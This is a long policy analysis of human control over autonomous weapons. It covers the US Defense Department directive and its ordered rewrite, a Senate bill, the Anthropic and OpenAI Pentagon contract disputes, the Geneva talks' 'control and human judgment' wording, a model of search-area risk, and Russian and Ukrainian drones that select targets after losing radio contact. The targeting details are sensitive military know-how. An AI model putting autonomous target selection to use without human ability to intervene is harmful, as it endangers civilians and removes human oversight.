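
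International humanitarian law already requires much of this. An attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, refrain from attacks that would harm civilians excessively and take precautions to spare them. The United States argues that people remain responsible for these duties whatever the weapon does. The duties are also largely matters of degree. No treaty gives a number for "excessive" civilian harm, since what counts as excessive depends on what the attack is meant to achieve. A commander who must make that judgment anyway can reasonably decide how closely to supervise the weapon.

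American officials also object that a fixed threshold would restrain only the countries that obey it. If one army kept a person in charge of every strike while its enemy's drones searched for targets on their own, the first army would lose drones to jamming that barely affected the second. War on the Rocks stresses that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. This is a strong argument against a limit that one country adopts alone, but a weaker one against a mutual limit that the threat of retaliation could enforce, provided each side can see the other's breaches.

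A flexible policy also stays current longer. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy in this field outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, said that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits, according to Breaking Defense, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) described its core as unchanged. Drones changed a great deal in the decade before the revision, so at least the wording of the standard has proved durable.

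The directive's defenders can also point to the senior review, which moves the judgment to people far from the fighting, who make it before a war gives them a reason to hurry. This gives a graded standard some of the advantages of a limit that an army sets in peacetime.

### Why critics expect it to weaken

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, called the new directive inadequate in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. It objected that the directive manages the development of autonomous weapons when binding law should prohibit some of them. It also pointed out that the policy does not cover agencies outside the Defense Department that might use such weapons, such as the CIA. The organisation has long preferred the word "control" to "judgment", because a person can form a judgment about an attack without having the power to stop it.

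The directive partly meets this last objection by requiring that operator-supervised weapons let an operator intervene. It has no equivalent requirement for autonomous weapons that fight beyond radio contact. The operator of such a weapon can exercise no judgment after launch, yet the weapon can still comply with the directive if the reviewers think that is appropriate.

In their Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani give a sympathetic account of the American position. They think flexible judgment may work well in short, narrow engagements where operators can stay focused, but doubt that it will work in a long war where computers generate large numbers of targets. They cite reports from Gaza that Israeli officers spent about twenty seconds on each target, and warn that in such conditions even "appropriate levels of human judgment" can quickly become nominal oversight. They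 recommend minimum review procedures, more explainable systems and stricter control over high-risk functions.

Israel does not operate under the American directive, so the Gaza example cannot show that the directive failed. The example also involves people approving a list of targets rather than launching an autonomous weapon. But the pressure would be much the same. An officer with 500 targets to approve and too few staff will be more willing to accept twenty seconds per target as appropriate than he was when he had five targets. The senior review can do little about this because it takes place before fielding and examines what operators are able to do, not how long they spend on each target in the third month of a war.

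### The rewrite and the Senate bill

The directive is only department policy, and a president can order the department to change it. President Trump did so on 5 June 2026, in a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use.

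The Pentagon has meanwhile been reorganising to field more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new four-star headquarters for autonomous warfare to start operating by October 2027. Its mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, so its commander will have a stake in how the Pentagon defines "appropriate".

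Members of Congress from both parties want to put some of the existing policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act, finished on 10 June, includes a framework for military AI. According to Arms Control Today, the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and borrows from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's contribution aims to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

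The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stronger than the directive, which only requires designers to make such judgment possible. But the draft does not specify how much judgment is enough, or what it would look like in practice. The department could comply by declaring its present practice appropriate, as it can now.

The more specific duties would probably restrain the Pentagon more. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an attack, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would be easier to check than a person's judgment. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The duty to allow supervision might rule out a drone that searches alone after jamming cuts its link, though Pentagon lawyers would presumably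 reply that the drone allows supervision whenever the link works.

The committee's draft flatly forbids the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, without reference to "appropriate levels" of human judgment. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting too. For conventional weapons, it largely endorsed autonomy and urged the department to "maximize uses" of it. The stricter nuclear rule is understandable, since a nuclear launch is a single, rare decision, not one that must be made thousands of times a day. The office that would check whether autonomous weapons work as intended faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

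As far as public records show, the draft has not become law. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. At the end of November, the Pentagon was preparing to set up its new command under existing powers in case Congress did not act.

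### A firmer limit from a supplier

A company that sells software to an army can also set limits by refusing to allow certain uses. Anthropic tried to do this with Claude, asking that its Pentagon contract rule out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Both were yes-or-no limits, at least compared with the directive. But in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. American law bans no type of autonomous weapon as such, so accepting that term would have left the Pentagon's own graded standard as the main restraint.

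Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He objected that current AI models were too unreliable for the task and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. But he did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. Anthropic's limit ruled out present use but was openly temporary, so it had little in common with the stigma against gas.

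Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote the same day that the department had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Hegseth's January order had likewise called for models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. This position is reasonable in principle, since voters can remove a government but not a software company, and an army needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. But if the Pentagon really had no wish to use Claude in such weapons, Anthropic's clause would have barely constrained it at the time, so it evidently placed a high value on being free to change its mind.

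When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, restricting the company's role in military contracts. Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August a federal court in California found one of them to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ("Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld", November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case ("Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case", The Next Web, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

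Neither court had to decide whether a ban on fully autonomous weapons is a good idea. But the appeals court's reasoning could matter to other suppliers. Most AI developers can alter or restrict their own models, so any that insists on a limit might face the same accusation.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published its main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, using the Pentagon's new name. The contract allows all lawful uses, but bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Lieber Institute article also describes the agreement as referring to existing policy requirements. The directive requires appropriate judgment and lets senior officials approve weapons that select their own targets. Once they have approved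 such a weapon, it is unclear what the clause would still forbid, although it sounds close to what Anthropic wanted.

OpenAI said it was also confident because it would run its models only in data centres, keep its own safety systems in place and have its cleared staff involved. The first condition is an obstacle to using the models in a drone that has lost its radio link, because the drone cannot reach a distant data centre. That obstacle depends on equipment rather than on how anyone interprets a phrase. It would do less to stop a model in a data centre from assigning targets to a fleet of drones that are still connected.

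OpenAI also argued that a looser directive would not loosen the agreement, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed it. If so, the rewrite that Trump ordered in June would not affect the contract. But the contract would still refer to the January 2023 directive, which does not define its standard and allows a waiver for urgent military need.

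## The international wording negotiated in Geneva

The United States can rewrite its directive alone. A limit shared by enemies needs wording that both sides have accepted, and diplomats in Geneva have been looking for such wording since 2014. On 4 September 2026 they agreed that lethal autonomous weapons require "control and human judgment". Campaigners had started from "meaningful human control", which sounds stronger, but its supporters never settled how much control it required.

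### What "meaningful human control" might require

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. The group later explained it with two extreme cases. Most people object to a machine that uses force with no human control at all. But someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding what is happening, has no real control either. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude the second case. It didn't specify how much more control was enough, so governments with very different weapons could all support the phrase.

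Horowitz and Scharre (2015) proposed a practical test in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to be sure the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must also be good enough for them to control it effectively. The test does not require anyone to watch the weapon after launch, so it would permit a homing missile that nobody can recall. It would even permit a weapon to search for tanks for an hour over a desert that the commander knows is empty of civilians, but not over a town he knows little about.

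The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof was less keen to define the phrase precisely. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she argued that imprecision has benefits when many countries have to agree on a standard for a new technology. She did want a floor, meaning that no interpretation of the phrase should weaken the existing protections of international humanitarian law. An army could not excuse a careless attack by saying a human was in control. But the floor permits any search that the law of war permits, so it adds no new limit on autonomy.

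*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a soldier would hold fire because a school bus had pulled up beside a tank, his drone must hold fire too. The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for the result.

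Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. A very capable drone could search for two days and remain under meaningful human control, while a crude one could fail within minutes because it cannot recognise a bus. Here is roughly how each account would treat three familiar cases:

| Case | Horowitz and Scharre | Crootof | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone follows a tank that a soldier marked | Permitted if he knew enough about the surroundings | Permitted if lawful | Permitted if the drone still acts on his reasons |
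| A drone searches a district for an hour for any armoured vehicle | Permitted if he knows enough about the district | Permitted if lawful | Permitted if the drone would hold fire when he would |
| An exhausted operator approves a strike every few seconds | Forbidden | Forbidden if the law requires a closer check | Probably forbidden |

A conscientious army could learn something from all three accounts, but its enemy could hardly use any of them to detect a breach. The enemy would have to find out what the soldier knew, whether the attack was lawful given that knowledge, or how the software reacts to a bus. The tracking condition also allows more autonomy as software improves. This is reasonable if the software has in fact improved, but the army testing it also wants to use it.

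### Talks that any country can block

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, and the Geneva expert group began work in 2017. According to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch briefing, the convention's 128 parties include all the major military powers. Decisions need consensus, so any party can block one. This slows the talks, but no party can later complain that the others outvoted it.

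The group's early results were modest. Its 2019 guiding principles called for "human-machine interaction", which "may take various forms", to keep the use of these weapons lawful. In 2023 it added that countries should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The convention's members then asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Instrument" could mean a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about whether to have a treaty could work on the same draft.

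Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised that draft repeatedly from 2024 onwards. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). That week Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 countries agreed. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might well fail to reach consensus. The group reached consensus on its last evening, after the Chair had proposed stopping the clock.

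The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was the draft on the table when the final year began. ThePrint quoted its phrase for the human role during the March session. Set beside the report of September 2026, it shows how the wording moved:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |
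| How the parts of the weapon belong together | "functionally integrated combination" | a combination "operating together" |
| What the weapon does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life |

### Putting "control" first

Delegates began the final week with a draft that still had "human judgment and control". In den Bosch suggested changing this to "control and human judgment", so that "human" would describe only "judgment" instead of both nouns. The control might then come from something else, such as software that turns a drone back at the edge of a permitted area.

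Israel supported the reversal. According to a computer-generated transcript (United Nations, 2026), its delegate objected that the old phrase suggested that somebody would control the weapon continuously. Israel wanted to allow for judgment that people exercise beforehand, when they design the system, set its limits, plan the mission and decide to activate it. The United Kingdom also approved, because it saw direct human control as only one of several kinds of control that keep an attack lawful. The British delegate thought it essential that humans make the legal judgments and that controls on the weapon and its use put those judgments into effect.

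Greece preferred the old word order but could accept the new one because the draft went on to specify that humans exercise the control. Norway was more reluctant and called the reversal a major concession. Pakistan warned that "control" without "human" in front of it could suggest that a machine might control itself.

According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the last day that it accepted the phrase on the understanding that the wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The new phrase keeps "control", the word that Human Rights Watch prefers, but does not specify whose control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the organisation concluded that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient foundation for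 negotiating a treaty.

The sentence that followed the words probably mattered more than their order. Under the Chair's draft, people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with humanitarian law. Norway objected that this made a decision before activation sound sufficient in every case, although humanitarian law also requires constant care and a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that the determination could replace control. A government could conclude in good faith that a drone would attack lawfully, then launch it with no way to restrain it. Israel, by contrast, worried that the sentence might require a human determination for every use, and proposed requiring only that the use comply with the law.

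Ireland suggested that humans should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds. Norway read Ireland's proposal more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a judgment at some moment, a person must be able to make the weapon follow that judgment at that moment. On this reading, a ship's crew could let its guns fire at missiles automatically, but would need to be able to switch the guns off if an airliner approached.

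The United States offered a different standard, "good faith human judgement and care". Under it, a commander would be judged by how he behaved, given what he could reasonably have known. The law of war often treats honest mistakes this way, and it would be unfair to blame a commander for a bus that nobody could have foreseen. But Pakistan's delegate pointed out that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. A commander who studies a district for hours has taken care, but if he then launches a drone that nobody can call back for two days, he has no capacity to stop it.

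The reversal alone changes little for a soldier who sends a drone to search a district for an hour. He has chosen the district, the hour and the target class, which is a form of indirect control, and the earlier draft also made clear that control need not be constant or direct. Ireland's proposal, a duty to be able to intervene, could have changed much more. If refugees enter the district after twenty minutes, he may need to stop the drone, which requires a radio link that the enemy has not jammed. Unlike a duty to judge carefully before launch, Ireland's proposal would therefore restrict the use of autonomy that armies value most.

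### Paragraph 25 and the "specific group of targets"

The final report describes the weapons it covers more precisely than the control they require. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can find and attack targets, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In den Bosch recorded the understanding that a weapon's capability determines whether it fits this description, regardless of its purpose or primary function.

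This makes the category wide. The Phalanx gun mainly shoots down missiles, but it seems to qualify if it can also kill people without an operator's intervention. An Altius drone that can run a whole mission would qualify even when its operator picks every target, although the American directive might then class it as semi-autonomous. Armies could accept such a wide description without giving up much because the paragraph prohibits nothing, and it leaves governments free to adopt a different understanding later.

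The international lawyer Aurel Sari thinks the description may even be too broad. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he notes that earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" parts, which left out equipment that merely helps. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch believed that "operating together" meant the same as "functionally integrated". Sari doubts this because a modern army can connect sensors, software and weapons in combinations that change from one attack to the next. Read literally, paragraph 25 could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon because the sensor might one day supply a target, and it might then need a legal review.

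The paragraph also excludes a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that this is a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they specify only a category and the system chooses objects within it, the exclusion does not apply. The word "specific" was one of the late additions, and a United Nations transcript of 31 August shows Nigeria supporting it.

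This is very close to the American directive's distinction between "specific target groups" and general classes of target. Paragraph 25 covers a drone sent to find any tank in a district, but not a drone sent after one formation of tanks. Schelling would probably have liked this distinction because it is one of kind, not degree, so a longer search or a better camera does not change which side a drone falls on.

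In den Bosch's explanation still does not settle how large or how scattered a group can be. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, the commander identified the formation, so the exclusion seems to apply, yet the drones have to work out which tanks belonged to it. A commander could also name a much larger group, such as every vehicle in an enemy division, which may be spread over hundreds of square kilometres and mixed with other vehicles. The software would then do most of the selecting, although a human had technically determined the group. In den Bosch also gave his explanation as a statement for the record, outside the negotiated paragraph.

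### Measures with no numbers

The report also lists measures for exercising control and judgment. Delegates debated this list as paragraph 38, but after deletions it had become paragraph 36 by the last evening. The version they debated included being able to limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. An army at war would want to loosen these limits.

The Red Cross delegate observed that the measures set no precise limit on the size of the area or the length of time. Some required only that the user *can* impose a limit, whether or not the user does so. The delegate was defending the list, since measures this general gave governments little excuse for making them optional. But the remark also shows that the list would do little to prevent slippage. An army could go from two-minute searches to 33-hour searches and still comply with the looser measures,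 as long as somebody could have chosen a shorter time.

Governments could not agree on whether the measures should be compulsory. Bangladesh and Egypt wanted firm obligations. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to present them as examples to use "where appropriate". The list's opening line, by In den Bosch, left the question open. Norway's delegate called it clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan preferred a mandatory list but was willing to keep the ambiguity because the likely alternative was an optional list.

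Two more exact measures had already disappeared from the draft by then, and the Red Cross asked for both to be restored. One would have allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house is a military objective only while fighters are using it, and a drone may arrive after they have left and a family has returned. The other measure would have limited the number of engagements a weapon may carry out. Norway and Nigeria also wanted it restored, and Norway explained that a weapon could stop after a set number of attacks until somebody authorised more. The Chair thought "scale of operation" already covered this, but an investigator with a drone's log could check a number much more easily.

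On 3 September, In den Bosch removed a paragraph that covered, among other subjects, the manufacture of these weapons. He explained that some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties (United Nations, 2026). Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that diluting it further could cause the whole package to fail. A week after the report's adoption, Austria complained at the preparatory meeting for November's conference that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a United Nations transcript.

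### Two more years

The convention's members met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

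The members gave themselves two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), but left open whether it would be legally binding. Most of the night's argument was over a few words. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some countries had refused the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". Løvold names Russia as the country that refused. Thöni expects the coming talks to determine which weapons international humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. A diplomat from a country that wanted binding rules told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

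At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had already called human control an important means of complying with humanitarian law, but it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each country to decide the specific forms and methods of control for itself. It also welcomed the expert group's report. Since Russia held all of these views at once, the words "control and human judgment" seem to require little of a government.

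### Dilution or a first agreement

Campaigners describe the November mandate as "watered-down", and the earlier wording changes fit that description. "Context-appropriate" replaced "meaningful", "human" no longer stood next to "control", and the draft lost its more exact measures. Each change made it easier for an army to accept the text without changing its practices.

Some of the negotiating governments were at war at the time. Reuters noted growing alarm about the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Russia and Israel already had a fairly good idea of which breaches of the standard would help them, so wartime pressure to loosen it may already have influenced its wording.

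The report is still the most specific text on the human role that all the convention's parties have accepted. The 2019 principles mentioned control only in connection with the human chain of command. The new report requires human judgment and control in the use of these weapons, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel did not block it. A stricter text would not have restrained those countries if they had rejected it. Weak texts can also become useful later, as the failed declaration of 1899 did for the diplomats who banned gas in the 1920s.

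The wording on the human role is better described as diluted. Two enemies could both accept "control and human judgment" and still expect very different things of each other. If one of them launched a drone that spent two days searching beyond radio contact, Norway could argue that nobody had kept the capacity to act on a new judgment, and Israel could answer that people had exercised their judgment when they set the drone's limits. Schelling thought a treaty helps enemies by giving them the same limit to think of, but this phrase can be read as setting several different limits.

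Paragraph 25 is a more useful achievement. Governments that disagree on most other points have accepted a distinction between attacking a group that people picked and attacking whatever fits a category. A later rule could base a prohibition on that distinction. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026), for example, calls for a ban on systems that target people. Any of the convention's 128 parties could block such a rule, and some observers and former officers want governments to consider a process outside the convention. A majority could probably write a firmer treaty there, but probably without the signatures of several states whose armies are most likely to use these weapons.

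## Longer engagement windows and wider target classes

The measures that diplomats debated in Geneva do not specify how many hours a weapon may search or how many square kilometres it may cover. These numbers matter because a commander decides from what he knows at launch, and the area keeps changing afterwards. In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies towards drones that fly further without an operator and, in some cases, select their own targets.

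### What arrives after launch

Suppose a commander has watched a stretch of countryside closely enough to know that everything in it that looks like a tank is an enemy tank. He launches a drone programmed to attack anything that looks like one. He was right at launch, so the main danger comes from lookalikes that arrive later, such as a tractor towing machinery or a vehicle from his own side. If r lookalikes enter each square kilometre per hour, a drone that watches A square kilometres for t hours will encounter r × A × t of them on average.

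Let r be 0.02, or one lookalike per square kilometre every 50 hours. A search of 4 square kilometres lasting three minutes (0.05 hours) then meets 0.02 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.004 of them, while a search of 100 square kilometres lasting six hours meets 12. If the lookalikes arrive independently, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−rAt), which gives the last column here:

| Area searched | Duration | Lookalikes expected | Chance of at least one |
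|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km² | 3 minutes | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 4 km² | 15 minutes | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 km² | 30 minutes | 0.1 | 10% |
| 25 km² | 1 hour | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50 km² | 3 hours | 3 | 95% |
| 100 km² | 6 hours | 12 | over 99.9% |

Each row differs from the one above it only in degree, but the commander can reasonably rely on his original information in the first search and almost certainly can't in the last.

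The same formula helps to explain why some governments dislike a fixed limit. Over an empty desert r may be close to zero, so even a six-hour search does little harm. Better software also lowers r. If five civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre per hour and the software mistakes one in 250 of them for a tank, r is 5 × 0.004 = 0.02. Halving the error rate would let the commander search for twice as long at the same risk, but a fixed limit in minutes would stay the same.

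A wider target class can easily cancel such an improvement. If the enemy starts carrying troops in pickup trucks, the commander may want the drone to attack those too. If one civilian vehicle in 20 is a pickup, r rises to at least 0.25, more than twelve times its earlier value. The drone would then encounter about 150 lookalikes in its six-hour search instead of 12. The army estimates r itself, and the enemy has no practical way to check the estimate.

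### Missiles and the Harpy on the same scale

Many homing missiles, such as the HARM with its flight of about four and a half minutes, belong near the top of this scale.

Long-range anti-ship missiles belong further down because ships move. A missile that flies 400 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour arrives after about 27 minutes. In that time a ship travelling at 55 kilometres an hour can go 24 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 1,900 square kilometres. Unless the crew can send the missile updates, it may have to find the ship within that circle, which in a busy shipping lane could also contain several merchant ships.

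The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres, so it would cover 1,000 square kilometres in one flight even if it detected radars only within a kilometre on either side. But few civilian objects emit a signal like that of an air defence radar, so r is very small and the long search is less dangerous to civilians than it sounds. Most of the newer drones in Ukraine instead find their targets with a camera, which can pick out vehicles and people, and these are far more common than radars.

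### How jamming moved the last human decision

Ukrainian units have largely solved the problem of jammed radio links by using automatic guidance, according to the website Trench Art. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes an add-on module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that helps the operator recognise an object and lock on to it. The software then steers the drone through the last stretch, even if the pilot has lost the video feed.

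Both sides took up this idea at about the same time. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. Russian developers first tested the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with similar abilities, that June, and announced serial production in May 2025. They said it would strike by itself only after an operator had determined the target.

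Such drones were still rare in early 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) put the Ukrainian total at about 10,000, or 0.5% of purchases, though the true figure may have been much higher. The CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance. Her figure is an outsider's estimate of a plan and doesn't show how many of these drones reached the front.

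The reason for the plan was a large improvement in accuracy. *Engines of war*, a magazine article, gives a hit rate of 10–20% for manually piloted drones and 70–80% for those with automatic guidance, which can take control 2 kilometres or more from the target. Breaking Defense gives a smaller improvement, three- or fourfold. Both articles draw on CSIS, so they are not really independent, and the benefit must vary with the weather, the jamming and the pilot. But an army under fire is unlikely to give up such an improvement, because on average it needs almost seven drones for each hit at a 15% hit rate and fewer than two at 75%.

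Drones can provide most of this benefit without choosing their own targets. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 2 kilometres in 72 seconds, following a target that a person has marked. A rule that a human must pick each target would permit this, so it would hinder an army much less than a rule that a human must steer every drone until it explodes.

The Bumblebee, a quadcopter from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, works this way. *Ukranian Drones* describes a Ukrainian pilot flying one towards abandoned warehouses near the Russian border, where a surveillance drone had spotted signs of an enemy drone team. Another pilot had already tried twice with ordinary quadcopters. The maker counted more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but that count doesn't show how many flights ended in a hit or how many attacks the software finished.

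LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) repeats a March 2026 claim by soldiers in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade that the Bumblebee drone can use a database to distinguish a particular target, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot. This could describe a drone that finishes a pilot's attack after losing the link, or one that starts an attack by itself.

Automatic guidance has meanwhile spread to aircraft with longer ranges. Trench Art dates large-scale use of the guidance on short-range Ukrainian quadcopters to 2025, and on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones to 2026. Russia put it into a fixed-wing drone called the Molniya, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). The Molniya first appeared in combat reports in May 2024. The original model cost about $300 and had a range of 30–40 kilometres, and its successor can fly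 up to 80 kilometres. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the newer model in September 2025, compared with 400 Lancets, which are loitering munitions that cost around $50,000 each.

All mass-produced Molniyas have some basic AI, but the standard version cannot identify what it is attacking. Once the operator has locked on, the software follows a moving object that contrasts with its background. The Lancet's automatic guidance may also be less advanced than its strikes suggest. Its maker, ZALA Aero, reported that it had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of the strike told CSIS that the Lancet's movements looked more like the work of a human pilot.

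### Drones that select their own targets

Russia went further with the V2U, the loitering munition that CSIS considers the closest to full autonomy. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, so their operators may still have been able to reach them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. This left no operator link to jam, but it also meant that no operator could approve or stop an attack. The electric version can fly 40–60 kilometres and the petrol version more than 100. If a V2U's camera can make out vehicles 200 metres to either side, it can search about 24 square kilometres in a 60-kilometre flight.

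The V2U has an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough for image recognition, and reportedly uses a neural network called YOLOv5 to find targets. This is stronger evidence of autonomy than the lack of a radio, since a drone without one could be flying to fixed coordinates. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in combat.

The most alarming incident Bondar describes is less convincing. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. She treats this as evidence that the group decided for itself. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so a human might have redirected the seven. Their flight path also can't show what their software had recognised.

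The best evidence of a machine-selected target comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones since May 2026. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on 3 July that Russia was using AI-controlled Molniya drones there in large numbers. Three days later, one of them exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men.

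According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone to that station, and it selected a target by itself on the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, lists the evidence. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found cameras and Jetson Orin computers, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted and held images of the terrain and code showing what kinds of object the drone would attack.

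The code is much stronger evidence than the missing antennas, because a drone that doesn't need to choose a target has little use for a list of targets. It comes close to the captured memory that could make a suspicion about a drone nearly certain. But the investigators were Ukrainian, and the reporters photographed computers from two drones other than the one that killed the three civilians.

Finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in a weapon shows that the weapon could run target-identification software, but not that it did. Nvidia sells the Jetson Orin for civilian robots at a few hundred dollars, and Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a new Russian cruise missile. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relays a Ukrainian general's statement that a new version of the long-range Shahed drone uses one to identify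 targets without coordinates.

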